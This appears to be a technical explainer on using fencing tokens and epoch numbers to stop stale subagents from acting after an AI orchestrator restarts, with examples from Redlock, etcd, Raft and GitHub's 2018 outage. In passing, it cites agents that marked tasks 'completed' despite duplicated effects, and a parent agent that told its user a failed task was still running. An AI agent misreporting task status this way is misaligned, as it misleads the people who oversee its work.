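# Fencing tokens and epoch numbers against stale subagents after an orchestrator restarts

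## How an old worker keeps acting after its coordinator is replaced

An epoch number increases each time authority over some work passes to a new holder. A fencing token is an epoch number sent with a request so that the receiver can refuse requests from holders whose authority has ended. Both come from distributed systems, in which programs on several machines coordinate by sending messages. They address a fault in which a coordinating process crashes or drops off the network, a replacement takes over, and workers that the first process started keep writing to shared files and databases under instructions that no longer apply.

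The fault can arise in any AI system where one agent hands work to others. An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, giving it tools such as a command line or an email account. An orchestrator is an AI agent, together with the program that runs it, that splits a job into tasks and starts another agent, called a subagent, to do each one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each subagent has its own context window (the text the model can draw on), tools and permissions, and returns only a summary of its work. Subagents run in the background by default and can start subagents of their own, down to three layers. The default limit is 20 at once in a session. According to *CoAgent* (2026), Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. A crash of the orchestrator can therefore leave many workers running.

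*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists four properties that a team of agents shares with a cluster of machines: each member sees only part of the state, members coordinate through messages, they work in parallel on shared data, and any of them can fail. The match is incomplete because classical theory often assumes well-defined failures such as a crash, while a language model can also fail by misreading its task. But a worker can outlive its coordinator in any system made of processes and messages, so the theory about this problem applies to agents more or less unchanged.

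### Runs, checkpoints and leases

A run is a continuous period in which one orchestrator process is in charge of a job; a restart begins a new run. The new run usually continues from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the orchestrator's state. *Overcoming Orchestration Bottlenecks at Exascale* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in EnsembleLauncher, a system for large batches of simulation and AI tasks. Each orchestrator periodically saves its state to disk, and on startup it looks for a saved file and merges the contents into its current state. The file doesn't include anything that happened between the last save and the crash.

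Systems commonly detect that a process is gone by using heartbeats, short messages that the process sends at regular intervals while it runs. In *HearthNet* (2026), language-model agents control smart-home devices, and the root agent marks another agent as unresponsive after two consecutive missed heartbeats.

A lease is a claim on work that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. Without the time limit, a crashed holder would block everyone else forever because it could not release its claim. A process can take a free lease with compare-and-set, an operation that checks whether a stored value is still the one the caller expected and, if so, replaces it, all in one indivisible step. If two processes try at the same moment, one succeeds and the other gets an error.

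Repeated requests need a different tool, the idempotency key, which is an identifier that lets a receiver recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. For example, a payment service that receives the same key twice charges the card once.

### The paused worker

An old worker can do damage even when the lock service works correctly. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the standard case, in which two client programs update the same file in shared storage and use a lease to avoid interfering with each other. The sequence below assumes a 30-second lease, and its times are only for illustration.

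1. At 0 seconds, client 1 acquires the lease. It reads the file and starts to work out a new version.
2. At 10 seconds, client 1 stops. Its language runtime has halted every thread in order to reclaim unused memory, a step known as garbage collection.
3. At 30 seconds, the lease lapses, because client 1 has not renewed it.
4. At 35 seconds, client 2 acquires the lease, reads the file, changes it and writes it back.
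5. At 60 seconds, client 1 resumes at the instruction where it stopped. It finishes its version and writes the file, over the top of client 2's work.

Client 2's change is lost, although no component malfunctioned. The lock service granted the lease to one client at a time, the storage server carried out two well-formed writes, and client 1 executed its program in order. Nothing in client 1's memory records the pause. In its program, the write comes right after the computation, and the variable that holds the lease has not changed.

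Having client 1 check the expiry time just before it writes makes the fault less likely but does not prevent it because, as Kleppmann points out, a pause can fall between the check and the write. The database HBase used to have this fault, and garbage collection has sometimes stopped programs for several minutes. The etcd project, whose data store many systems use for locking, publishes two small programs that reproduce the fault. Kleppmann's remedy is to number the leases, so that storage that has received client 2's number 34 rejects a write from client 1 with number 33.

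A process can pause for many reasons besides garbage collection. The processor may be overloaded, the process may be reading from a disk that is actually across a congested network, or an operator may accidentally send it a stop signal. Closing a laptop's lid usually pauses every process on it. The second reason an old worker may keep acting is a network partition, which leaves machines running on both sides but unable to reach each other. A worker cut off by the partition cannot renew its lease but may still be able to reach the storage. The third reason is a delayed request, which the worker sends on time but the network delivers late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

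Killing the old worker doesn't fully solve the problem, because a request it has already sent can arrive late and still do harm. *FencedLock*, Hazelcast's manual page for a distributed lock, describes a case in which the first client crashes permanently, but the network reorders the requests so that its write reaches the resource after the second client's.

A timeout cannot prove that a worker is dead, because a crashed worker, a slow worker and a worker whose messages are stuck in the network all produce the same silence. Kleppmann calls timeouts "just a guess" that something is wrong. Waiting longer makes the guess more reliable but never certain, and it delays recovery when the worker is dead. Hazelcast lets users set an infinite timeout, which prevents false expiry but lets a dead lock holder block everyone else indefinitely. The guess is harder with AI agents because a healthy agent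 can spend minutes on one step.

A coordinator can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failed worker as still running. *When Your Sub-Agent Dies and Nobody Notices*, a blog post about a bug in the agent framework OpenClaw, describes a parent agent that told its user for 40 minutes that a task was running. The task had failed immediately on a permission error, but the parent never received a message about the failure.

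### Split brain and zombie workers

Split brain is a state in which two processes both act as the coordinator of the same work. Each gives instructions or accepts writes, and their records diverge. With a zombie worker, there is one valid coordinator, but a worker from before the handover keeps acting. In an AI system, the zombie worker is a stale subagent, one that an orchestrator started in an earlier run and that is still working or still has requests in transit. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) uses "zombie" differently, for an agent temporarily disabled by hallucination or a gap in knowledge.

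Split brain and zombie workers need different remedies. To prevent split brain, designers commonly require a coordinator to win the votes of a majority of machines, since two separate majorities cannot exist at once. Voting does not stop a zombie worker, which still has its task, its credentials and perhaps a write in transit even after a perfect handover.

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes in unusual detail the damage split brain can do. At 22:52 UTC on October 21, routine work to replace failing optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data center. The partition lasted 43 seconds, which was long enough for Orchestrator, the program that manages GitHub's databases (and is unrelated to AI agents), to act. Its copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast formed a majority and began to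 move the role of primary, the database server that accepts writes, to the West Coast.

When the connection came back, GitHub's applications sent their writes to the West Coast. The old primaries on the East Coast still held several seconds of writes that had never reached the new ones. The vote had produced a single winner, but each coast now had data that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely move the primaries back.

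Twenty-one minutes after the partition, engineers knew that several database clusters were affected. By the time they settled on a plan, the West Coast databases had taken nearly 40 minutes of new writes. The engineers prioritized protecting data over recovering quickly, so they paused webhooks (automatic notifications to other services) and website builds, restored databases of several terabytes from backups, and waited for the copies to catch up. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about two thousand times as long as the partition. By then more than five million webhook events were waiting, and the system dropped about 200,000 that had exceeded an internal time limit.

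GitHub lost no user data. Few writes were stranded, with 954 in one of the busiest clusters, but engineers still had to work out which ones software could merge and which ones they would have to raise with users. Some users had already repeated the missing action themselves, so simply replaying the stranded writes could have applied the same change twice.

### A repository with three subagents

Suppose an orchestrator maintains a code repository, and its current run is epoch 7. It has started three subagents. A edits code and pushes the result to a branch, B runs the tests and reports the outcome, and C emails customers about a coming change. The orchestrator then crashes, and a supervising program restarts it from its last checkpoint as epoch 8 while all three subagents are still running.

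Whether a subagent outlives its coordinator depends on where it runs. In Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature in which one lead session directs several others, teammates run inside the lead's process by default and end with it. Anthropic warns that a lead that resumes a session may then try to message teammates that no longer exist. Teammates can also run in separate terminal sessions, which sometimes persist after the lead's session has ended. Claude Code also has an agent view, a screen for managing many agents at once, and Anthropic built the sessions a user dispatches from it to keep running after the user closes it.

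A command can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. In the bug report *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor found four test processes that had run for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. Their parent process had died, and the editor no longer showed them. This is only one user's report, but it closely matches subagent B's situation.

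Some designs make workers stop by themselves. In EnsembleLauncher, an orchestrator that detects the death of its parent sends a stop signal to everything below it, saves its state and exits. This shortens the time that old workers keep acting but does not eliminate it. Detection relies on heartbeats, so the children keep working until enough heartbeats are missed, and a stop signal cannot recall a request that has already been sent. Even an orderly shutdown takes time, since teammates in Claude Code finish their current request or tool call first.

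The run with epoch number 8 can therefore receive late results. B started its tests on the code as it stood in epoch 7, and its report may arrive after the new run has changed that code. The words "all tests pass" don't identify which version B tested. The report may still be valid, and B may have spent hours on it. If the checkpoint dates from before B started, the new run has no record of the task that the report is about.

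Late actions are harder to deal with, because they reach the outside world without passing through the orchestrator. A may push to a branch that the new run has already given to a replacement. C may send its emails while a second subagent writes to the same customers, because the checkpoint showed the task as unfinished and the new run started it again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, never counts a missing response, a timeout or the death of a process as evidence that an action did not happen. Restoring a checkpoint in that design does not undo external effects either, so customers would still have the emails even though the new run's memory had gone back to an earlier moment.

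Agents cannot be relied on to notice such repeats. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested how language-model agents handle faults that leave the outcome of a request unclear. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent still ended with the status "completed".

The workers keep the permissions that the old run gave them. The orchestrator's crash doesn't revoke A's credential for pushing to the repository or C's credential for the mail service. A restart can also revive permissions that the old run had used up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, lists this as a recovery failure, alongside duplicated side effects. For example, if a manager approved a single mailing and C sent it after the checkpoint was saved, the new run's records still show the approval as unused.

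## The fencing rule and what it guarantees

A shared resource that enforces fencing stores one number, its high-water mark m, which is the highest epoch number it has received so far. Every request carries the epoch number e of the run that issued it, and the resource compares e with m when the request arrives.

- If e ≥ m, the resource sets m to e and carries out the request, in one atomic step.
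- If e < m, the resource refuses the request and changes nothing.

"Atomic" means that no other request can take effect partway through the step. Before the first request arrives, m is 0.

The rule guarantees that the epoch numbers of accepted requests never decrease. Because the steps are atomic, the resource accepts requests in a definite order, and we can call their epoch numbers e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Just after the resource accepts request i, m equals eᵢ. Refusals don't change m, so it still equals eᵢ when the resource accepts the next request, which it does only if eᵢ₊₁ ≥ eᵢ. This is true for every i, so no accepted request has a lower number than one accepted before it. For example, once the resource has accepted a request from epoch 8, it can no longer accept any from epoch 7.

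The proof does not use clocks, so it holds whether a request from epoch 7 arrives a second late or a month late, and whether its sender paused, lost its connection or died after sending it. But it does depend on how the resource is built. If m is lost when the resource restarts, the resource comes back with m = 0 and accepts epoch 7 again. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, a post about the design of the company's lock, therefore includes saving the largest token permanently in its instructions for outside services. Every write must also pass through the check, and each run needs a higher number than the last, because the check cannot distinguish two runs that share a number.

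The resource must also perform the comparison and the write as one atomic step. Suppose m is 7 and the resource does them separately. A request from epoch 7 passes the comparison, but before its write happens, a request from epoch 8 also passes, writes its data and sets m to 8. The write from epoch 7 then overwrites the newer data and sets m back to 7. A database can avoid this by doing the comparison and the write in one transaction.

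The table lists pushes to the code repository in the earlier example, where subagent A belongs to epoch 7 and the orchestrator restarts as epoch 8. It later restarts again as epoch 9.

| Arrival | e | m before | Outcome | m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pushes a change | 7 | 7 | accepted | 7 |
| A's replacement pushes a change | 8 | 7 | accepted | 8 |
| A pushes again | 7 | 8 | refused | 8 |
| A's replacement pushes again | 8 | 8 | accepted | 8 |
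| A subagent of the third run pushes | 9 | 8 | accepted | 9 |
| A delayed push from the second run arrives | 8 | 9 | refused | 9 |

The fourth row shows why the rule requires "at least m" rather than "more than m". A run makes many requests under one number, and a strict inequality would accept only the first. Gaps in the numbering are harmless, so the third run could have been epoch 12.

### What still gets past the check

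The repository keeps accepting requests from epoch 7 until it receives one that carries an 8. Suppose the new run starts at noon and makes its first push at 12:05. If A pushes at 12:03, m is still 7 and the repository accepts the push. Hazelcast describes the same gap with two clients. The second already holds the lock, but the first wakes up and completes a request before the second has passed on its token. Hazelcast advises a new lock holder to send its token to every service it will use before it does anything with side effects. Each resource keeps its own mark, so a push to the repository under epoch 8 doesn't stop subagent C from sending email under epoch 7.

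An old write that arrives before the new run has looked at the repository is often harmless, because the result is the same as if A had pushed just before the crash. The write can cause problems once the new run has read something. Suppose a shared file records that the subagents have spent $100 of a job's budget, and m is 7.

1. The new run reads the file and gets $100. Its read carries no epoch number, so m stays at 7.
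2. A, which also read $100 before the crash, spends $30 and writes $130. Its number is 7, so the resource accepts the write.
3. The new run spends $20, adds it to the $100 it read, and writes $120. Its number is 8, so the resource accepts the write and sets m to 8.

The true total is $150, but the file shows $120. The accepted numbers were 7 and then 8, so the guarantee held throughout.

A reader described a similar case in a comment on Kleppmann's 2016 post. Two clients pause in turn, each while holding the lock, then wake and write in the order of their tokens, so the storage accepts both writes. Kleppmann agreed that this "does look risky" and thought it would be safe for some kinds of write and unsafe for others. He added that consensus algorithms, which let a group of machines agree on a value, also use epoch numbers but restrict what a new leader may write. In Paxos, for example, a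 new proposer sends its number before it proposes anything. Each machine that answers promises to refuse lower numbers and, in the same reply, reports what it has already accepted.

The new run must also raise m to 8 before it reads the budget file (one step in a longer takeover procedure). The resource then refuses A's write of $130. The file ends at $120, which is still wrong because A did spend $30, but A now gets an error, where before it was told its write had succeeded and the next write silently erased it. A version check, which accepts a write only if the file hasn't changed since the writer read it, would instead reject the new run's write of $120, and the new run would have to read the file again.

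Fencing doesn't prevent duplicate or conflicting requests within a single epoch. If a subagent in epoch 8 sends the same email twice because the reply to its first request was lost, both requests carry an 8 and both pass. Two subagents in the same epoch can also overwrite each other's edits. Preventing the duplicate email requires an idempotency key, and preventing the overwrites requires version checks or an orchestrator that doesn't give two subagents the same file.

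A fence can also stop a job partway through. Say A is renaming a function that appears in three files and pushes each file separately. After two pushes succeed, the first request from epoch 8 arrives, so the repository rejects A's third push and the code no longer compiles. The rule applies to each request separately, even when several belong together, so the new run has to find the half-finished rename and either complete it or undo it.

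Finally, a current epoch number does not show that a request is sensible. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates this with two workers on one task. Worker A holds an outdated epoch, so the check stops its change. Worker B holds the current epoch, but its change must still go through normal validation. The current epoch gives B "the right to be evaluated, not a presumption of correctness". A subagent of epoch 8 that misreads its task and tries to delete the test suite will still pass the fence.

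### Reading more cannot replace checking

The new run in the budget example acted on a read that had gone out of date. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (Andreakis, 2026) proves how far a restarted process can fix this problem by reading more, or more carefully, before it acts. The proof was written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

The setting is a process that takes operations from a source, such as a database of orders, and delivers each one to a separate system, the sink, such as a mail provider. After each delivery the process saves a checkpoint. The delivery and the checkpoint are two separate events, and a crash can fall between them. The model has these main parts:

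- The commit log is the source's ordered record of operations that the sink should receive.
- The acceptance record is the sink's own permanent list of what it has accepted.
- The generation number counts restarts, and every request carries the generation in which the process sent it. It is an epoch number under another name.
- Requests in transit have left the sender but not reached the sink. They survive a crash of the sender.

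Suppose a log contains two orders that each require a confirmation email. In one execution, the process crashes just after the mail provider accepts the second email and just before the checkpoint. In another, it crashes just before sending the second email. Everything on the source's side is identical in both executions: the log, the queue of outgoing mail, the generation number, and a checkpoint that records one email as sent. A recovery rule that depends only on this information must do the same thing in both. If it sends the second email, the customer in the first execution gets it twice, and if it doesn't, the customer in the second execution never gets it.

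The theorem covers every function of the source-side state, so a better analysis of the logs won't help. More frequent checkpoints won't help either, because the process in the example already saves one after every email and the gap recurs with each delivery.

Reading the sink is better. Andreakis proved that if the restarted process can see a complete and current acceptance record, it can work out exactly which operations are missing and send only those. The proof needs a few conditions, including that the record starts without duplicates, and it assumes that the sink accepts each request the instant the process sends it. Real requests take time, so the provider's record may show no second email because the old process never sent one, or because the email is sitting in a retry queue. A second impossibility theorem uses two states with the same durable data, including the acceptance record,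 that differ only in whether a request is in transit. Resending can create a duplicate if the delayed request arrives afterwards, while not resending leaves the operation undelivered if no request was in transit.

Checking requests at the moment of acceptance avoids this dilemma. The sink refuses any request whose generation number is below a threshold, which Andreakis calls an arrival fence. In a single atomic step, recovery reads the acceptance record, delivers what is missing and sets the threshold to one more than the crashed run's number. If the crashed run was generation 7, the threshold becomes 8, and the sink refuses the delayed email whenever it arrives. Andreakis proved that the acceptance record then contains every required operation up to the chosen point in the log exactly once, and that late arrivals cannot change it. Reading the generation number did not help the restarted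 process, since the number was the same in both executions, but the sink can use it to refuse late requests.

This threshold differs from the plain high-water mark only in that it rises in the same step as the read, so an old write cannot succeed after the new run has read the state.

Andreakis also modelled two recovery processes alive at once, which can happen when a supervisor stops receiving one process's heartbeats and starts another. Without a fence, if each process chooses once what to send and then sends it once, some order of events leaves a duplicate or a missing delivery, however the processes choose and even if both can see the entire state. To prevent this, a recovery process first makes a claim, setting the fence to its own number and reading the acceptance record in one atomic step. The sink later accepts its requests only if no process has claimed with a higher number since.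 This model is the closer match for an orchestrator that starts its new run under a new epoch number. The claim must come before the work, because a process that raises the fence at the end leaves time for an earlier worker's requests to get in. The guarantee also requires that the source commits nothing new in the range under recovery between the claim and the sending.

Fencing can cause omissions, which Andreakis proved as a corollary. Suppose recovery covers the log only up to order 1, while a delayed request from the old run is carrying the email for order 2. Without a fence, that request arrives and completes the record, with no duplicate. With the fence, the sink rejects it, and order 2 has no email until somebody sends it again. In the repository, a rejected push may likewise contain a good fix that the new run still needs. The loss is easy to miss because, as Andreakis points out,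 customers complain about duplicates, whereas an omission leaves no error anywhere. An orchestrator that uses fencing should therefore keep a list of rejected requests and compare it with outstanding work.

The theorems cover one source and one sink. They assume the fenced recovery step is indivisible, so an implementation that performs it in several steps needs a separate argument to cover a crash partway through.

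### The Redlock exchange

In February 2016, Kleppmann and Salvatore Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, argued publicly about whether fencing tokens need to be in order at all. The argument concerned Redlock, a locking algorithm Sanfilippo designed for the in-memory database Redis. A client asks five independent Redis servers to record that it holds the lock, with an expiry time and a large random value that identifies the client's claim. The client has the lock if a majority agree before the time runs out. Kleppmann (2016) published a critique on February 8, and antirez (2016) replied the next day.

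Kleppmann began by asking what the lock is for. Some locks only save effort, and if one fails, two machines do the same computation or a user gets a notification twice. For these he thought a single Redis server was enough and five were a waste. Other locks protect correctness, and if one fails, the result may be a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug. He thought these need fencing tokens, which Redlock cannot produce because its random values have no order. He also doubted that a counter would be easy to add. A counter on one server disappears if the server fails, and counters on several servers fall out of sync.

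In reply, antirez asked why anyone would use a strong lock if the resource can already detect and refuse a conflicting write. He argued that locks are most useful when there is no other control over the resource, such as a physical object being moved or an outside company's interface, neither of which can compare tokens. He added that a store able to enforce the fencing rule must already process operations in a single consistent order, and could itself give Redlock's clients increasing numbers.

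He also argued that random tokens suffice. A client writes its random token into the resource when it starts work, and at the end the resource accepts the client's changes only if that token is still there. If another client has started in the meantime, the token has changed and the write fails.

In the comments under his post, Kleppmann explained to a reader why he wanted tokens to be ordered. If a request arrives with a random token that the storage has never received, the storage can't tell whether the client has just been granted the lock or got it long ago, paused before making any request, and has since lost it. It should accept the request only in the first case. The reader then proposed a scheme close to the one antirez had described, in which each writer sends back the token it read along with a new one of its own. Kleppmann called this viable and said that a lock may be overkill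 for someone who only wants to manage writes to a storage system.

Random tokens can prevent lost updates, as antirez rightly said, but they do not make the old holder give way to the new one. Suppose subagent A pauses before writing its token into the repository, and its replacement writes a token and starts work. A then wakes up, overwrites the replacement's token with its own, reads the current files and makes its change. No update is lost, because the replacement's write fails and it has to start again. But the repository has accepted a change from a stale subagent following instructions that no longer apply. To prevent this after an orchestrator restarts, the resource needs an ordered number to recognise A as the older of the two.

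The objection about resources that cannot check tokens still stands, and email is the obvious example for AI agents. Kleppmann replied to a reader that people use leases when they want exactly one instance of a process, such as one that sends a batch of emails. A system can use both a lease and a fence. The lease usually keeps two orchestrators from doing the same expensive work, and the fence protects the data when the lease fails.

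Kleppmann and antirez also disagreed about clocks. In one of Kleppmann's examples, client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C jumps forward, so C's record of the lock expires early, and client 2 gets the lock from C, D and E. Each client has now acquired the lock from a majority of the servers. In his reply, antirez said that administrators can configure clocks not to jump, and that Redlock only needs machines to measure a few seconds to within about 10%. He agreed that Redis should switch to a clock that nobody can set forward or back.

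In another of Kleppmann's examples, a client pauses while the servers' replies are in transit and, when it resumes, appears to hold a lock that has already expired. Redlock prevents this by reading the clock again after the replies arrive and giving up the lock if too much time has passed. Kleppmann conceded in the comments that he had overlooked this check, but added that a pause can still come after it. Antirez had also written that every lock with an expiry time has this weakness, but the two never agreed on whether ordered tokens are a realistic fix.

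### Jepsen's tests of etcd locks

Kleppmann had predicted that Redlock would probably fail a test by Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases by deliberately causing faults while they run. In his reply, antirez said he would welcome one. Four years later, Jepsen published tests of the locks in etcd. These are stronger evidence on the general question than a test of Redlock would have been, because etcd's servers agree on every change through a consensus algorithm called Raft, and Kleppmann had recommended consensus systems in place of Redlock. Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) nevertheless concluded that the locks "did not, and can not, guarantee mutual exclusion in asynchronous networks", meaning networks with no upper limit on delay. Ordinary reads and writes passed the tests.

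Jepsen ran etcd on clusters of five machines. It cut network connections, crashed and paused machines, set clocks wrong by up to hundreds of seconds, and added and removed members during the tests. Three of the tests concerned locks:

- Clients acquired and released locks at random while keeping their leases alive, and a checking program looked for histories that no correct lock could produce.
- Clients used a lock to protect a set of numbers held outside etcd. Each client read the set, waited about a second, and wrote it back with one new number added. Jepsen then counted the numbers that had gone missing.
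- Clients changed a set stored inside etcd, in transactions that took effect only if the client's lock still existed.

With leases of one to three seconds, the locks generally failed within a few minutes, even on healthy clusters where Jepsen had caused no faults. In the test with the outside set, five clients using two-second leases, with a pause every five seconds, reliably lost about 18% of the updates that the system had confirmed. Jepsen found no violations in the third test.

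Jepsen measured the 18% under conditions chosen to provoke failures, and longer leases make those failures rarer. A bug also contributed. If a client's lease ran out while it waited for a lock, etcd would still tell the client that it had the lock. The etcd team fixed this, but Jepsen argued that no fix could remove the failures completely, because a lock service cannot distinguish a dead client from a slow one, and a message can arrive after its sender has lost the lock.

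The clients in Jepsen's test held their data for only about one second between reading and writing, while an AI agent can work on a file for minutes before it pushes a change.

The etcd team accepted the finding. It said that etcd's locks safely guarantee mutual exclusion only for data inside etcd, in transactions that check revision numbers, and that the guarantee is weaker for outside resources. For those, Jepsen recommended the fencing rule. Every change to etcd's data gets a higher revision number than the last, so the revision number of a client's lock entry can serve as its fencing token if the outside resource checks it.

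## Where epoch numbers come from and when to raise them

The fencing rule works only if each new run gets a higher number than every run before it. The issuer, the program that hands out the numbers, has to meet three requirements:

- It never gives one number to two holders, even if both ask at the same moment.
- Every number it gives is higher than all the earlier ones, though it may skip some.
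- It saves its counter permanently before it hands out a number, so that a crash cannot make it issue that number again.

The time of day is an unreliable source of epoch numbers, because two machines can read the same time and setting a clock back produces lower numbers.

### Lock services and consensus algorithms

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's internal lock service issues such numbers. Chubby stores a generation number with each lock and raises it whenever the lock goes from free to held. A program that holds the lock can ask for a sequencer, a short string containing the lock's name, the type of hold (exclusive or shared) and the generation number. The program sends this string with its requests. The receiving server checks it against its own copy of Chubby's data or, if it has no connection to Chubby, against the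 most recent sequencer it has received, which serves as the high-water mark. Burrows estimated that an existing file server needs only one extra parameter on each write and one if-statement. A Chubby installation usually has five machines and works as long as three are running, so the generation numbers survive the loss of any two.

ZooKeeper, an open-source coordination service, numbers every change to its data with a pair (epoch, count). The epoch rises with each new leader, and the count rises with each change. According to Apache ZooKeeper's *ZooKeeper Internals*, a new leader takes the epoch e from the highest number it has seen and starts numbering at (e+1, 0).

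In Apache ZooKeeper's documented protocol, the servers agree on a new epoch before the leader uses it. Each server sends the leader the highest epoch it has accepted. Once a majority have done so, the leader proposes a higher number than any it received and waits for a majority to acknowledge it. Two leaders cannot obtain the same epoch, because any two majorities overlap and a server acknowledges a given epoch only once.

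Each half of the pair has only 32 bits, and any packed number can run out of room in this way. Apache ZooKeeper's *Rollover leader epoch when counter part of zxid reach limit*, an improvement request, notes that at 1,000 changes a second the counter runs out after 49.7 days and forces a new election.

Raft, the consensus algorithm in etcd, calls its epoch numbers terms. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes the election that issues them. A server that receives no message from a leader for a randomly chosen time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, adds one to its term, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes. Each server can vote only once per term and a candidate needs a majority to win, so if two servers are candidates in term 9, at most one can become leader. If the vote splits and neither wins, term 9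 has no leader and the next election is for term 10.

Each server saves its term and its vote to permanent storage before it replies. Without the saved vote, a server could vote for one candidate in term 9, crash, restart and vote for another in the same term, so two leaders could end up with the same term number.

### A counter in one database

Small systems don't need a consensus service of their own. Jarmak argues that a single durable database is enough for a modest fleet of agents, provided that it records epochs in transactions and survives the failure of the workers it governs. For the repository in the earlier example, the issuer could be one row in a table of jobs. A process that wants to replace run 7 sends this statement:

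```sql
UPDATE jobs
SET epoch = epoch + 1, holder = 'c41f'
WHERE job = 'repository' AND epoch = 7
RETURNING epoch;
```

Suppose two supervising programs both declare run 7 dead, and each starts a replacement. The database runs the two updates one after the other. The first replacement gets the number 8. The row now contains 8, so the condition `epoch = 7` fails for the second update, and the second replacement gets no number and exits. Without that condition, it would get 9, and two orchestrators would start work before one shut the other out.

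The `holder` column contains a random name that each process generates. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the process has no confirmation that its update succeeded. It can reconnect and read the row. If the row contains its own name, it holds epoch 8.

The database must save the new number before the process uses it, but a saved number can still be lost. Many databases confirm a change before replicating it to a standby server. If the main server fails in between, the standby may take over without the latest changes, as happened to GitHub in 2018. If the missing change is the step from 7 to 8, the next run also gets 8. To prevent this, the database can wait for the standby to store the change before confirming it. An orchestrator restarts so rarely that the delay hardly matters.

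### Random session identifiers

Apache Flink, a stream-processing system, uses random identifiers as fencing tokens. A component that becomes leader gets a new session identifier and attaches it to its critical messages, and the receiver compares the identifier with the one it expects. In one Flink error message, the receiver ignores a request because its 32-character token "did not match the expected fencing token".

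Random identifiers need no saved counter, and they practically never repeat, even after somebody restores an old backup. They also distinguish two periods in which the same process was leader. Apache Flink's *Check for leadership with leader session id* added the identifier to the leadership check because asking only whether a process is the leader doesn't show which of its periods as leader a request belongs to.

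But random tokens have no order, which was Kleppmann's objection to Redlock, so a receiver has to learn from somewhere else which token is current. In a development version of Apache Flink, the resource manager verified the session identifier of each job manager that registered, then listened for changes of leadership. Until it learns of a change, such a receiver accepts requests from the old leader and refuses those from the new one. With ordered numbers, a receiver can refuse run 7 as soon as it gets the first request from run 8. This matters a lot for AI agents because many of the resources they use belong to other companies, which are unlikely to track leader elections in someone else's orchestrator.

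A system can also check ordered epoch numbers for equality. Apache Kafka is a system that stores and forwards messages. Its design proposal *Allow fetchers to detect and handle log truncation* has the leader refuse any request for data whose epoch differs from the leader's own. Because the epochs are ordered, a mismatch still shows which side is behind.

### Why the counter must be outside the checkpoint

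An orchestrator that already saves checkpoints could keep its epoch number there and add one at each restart. The trouble is that this can issue the same number twice:

1. During run 6, the orchestrator saves a checkpoint that contains the number 6, and later crashes.
2. It restarts from the checkpoint, adds one and begins run 7. It starts subagent A, which edits the code.
3. The orchestrator crashes again before it has saved a new checkpoint. A keeps working.
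4. The orchestrator restarts from the same checkpoint, adds one to 6 and gets 7 again. It starts a replacement for A.

A and its replacement now both carry epoch 7, which is also the repository's high-water mark, so the repository accepts every push from both and logs no error. A counter that had fallen further back would have done less damage. If the new run had started at epoch 5, the repository would have refused all its pushes, and somebody would soon have noticed.

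The orchestrator could save the new number in the checkpoint before it starts any subagent. That prevents the repeat in this sequence, but a number can still repeat if an operator deliberately restores an older checkpoint, for example to undo a bad plan, or if two processes start from copies of the same file. Restoring a checkpoint takes the orchestrator back to an earlier state, but the epoch number must never go back. If the counter is in a separate database, the row still contains 7 at step 4 and the new run gets 8.

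An operator may also have to restore the issuer from a backup. etcd's *Disaster recovery* warns that clients may then see the revision number drop by hundreds or thousands, which is dangerous for anyone who uses revisions as fencing tokens. A restore option prevents this by adding a fixed amount to the restored number. The manual suggests one billion for a week-old backup, which is enough if etcd handled fewer than 1,500 writes a second. An orchestrator's counter rises only when the orchestrator restarts, so a much smaller increase would be enough.

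### What gets a number

A run number alone is too coarse for some failures. Jarmak gives separate identities to seven things that a system of coding agents has to keep apart, four of which bear on fencing:

| Identity | What it names | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | something that should happen once | rename a function | never |
| Ownership epoch | a period of authority to write for that work | 8 | when a different worker takes over |
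| Attempt | one execution of the work | A's second try | at every retry |
| Effect | one change visible outside the system | one email to one customer | never, however often the request repeats |

The other three identify the code version a worker started from, the version it produced, and each run of a check on the result.

Jarmak also states eleven contracts, numbered I1 to I11, that the surrounding system should enforce whatever the quality of the model. Five of them define what the identities in the table are for:

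- I1: accepted work either reaches an end or stays visibly pending.
- I2: only the current ownership epoch may commit a change to a protected resource, even if an older worker is still running.
- I3: a late completion from an outdated worker cannot mark the work as done.
- I4: a retry is a new attempt at the same work, never a second piece of work.
- I5: repeating an external effect must be harmless, or else the system must record the outcome as uncertain.

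The remaining contracts cover conflicting records, test results (which count only for the version tested), failures of the checking software, work that waits forever, recovery code and audit trails. The scheme is an engineering proposal, and Jarmak rates none of the evidence in that chapter as strong.

Under this scheme, an ordinary retry keeps the ownership epoch, and a reassignment to a different worker raises it. Each attempt still needs its own identity. An issue on Apache's tracker describes a Flink worker that restarted under its old identifier. The coordinator treated its registration as a duplicate and ignored it. The proposed fix was a session identifier to distinguish a new start from a repeated message.

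Keeping the epoch on a retry is safe only if the earlier attempt has ended. If the orchestrator retries because A has stopped responding, the old attempt may still be running, and both attempts would pass a fence that compares only epochs. The orchestrator should therefore raise the epoch in that case, as it would for a reassignment, and keep it only when it has seen the process exit and knows that no request is still in transit.

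### Subagents that start subagents

Jarmak's ownership epoch covers one piece of work, while the 8 in the repository example covers a whole run. An orchestrator needs both. If it gives up on A during run 8 and hands A's task to another subagent, the run number is still 8, so A's late pushes pass the check. The same problem applies to any helpers A has started, because they become stale along with A.

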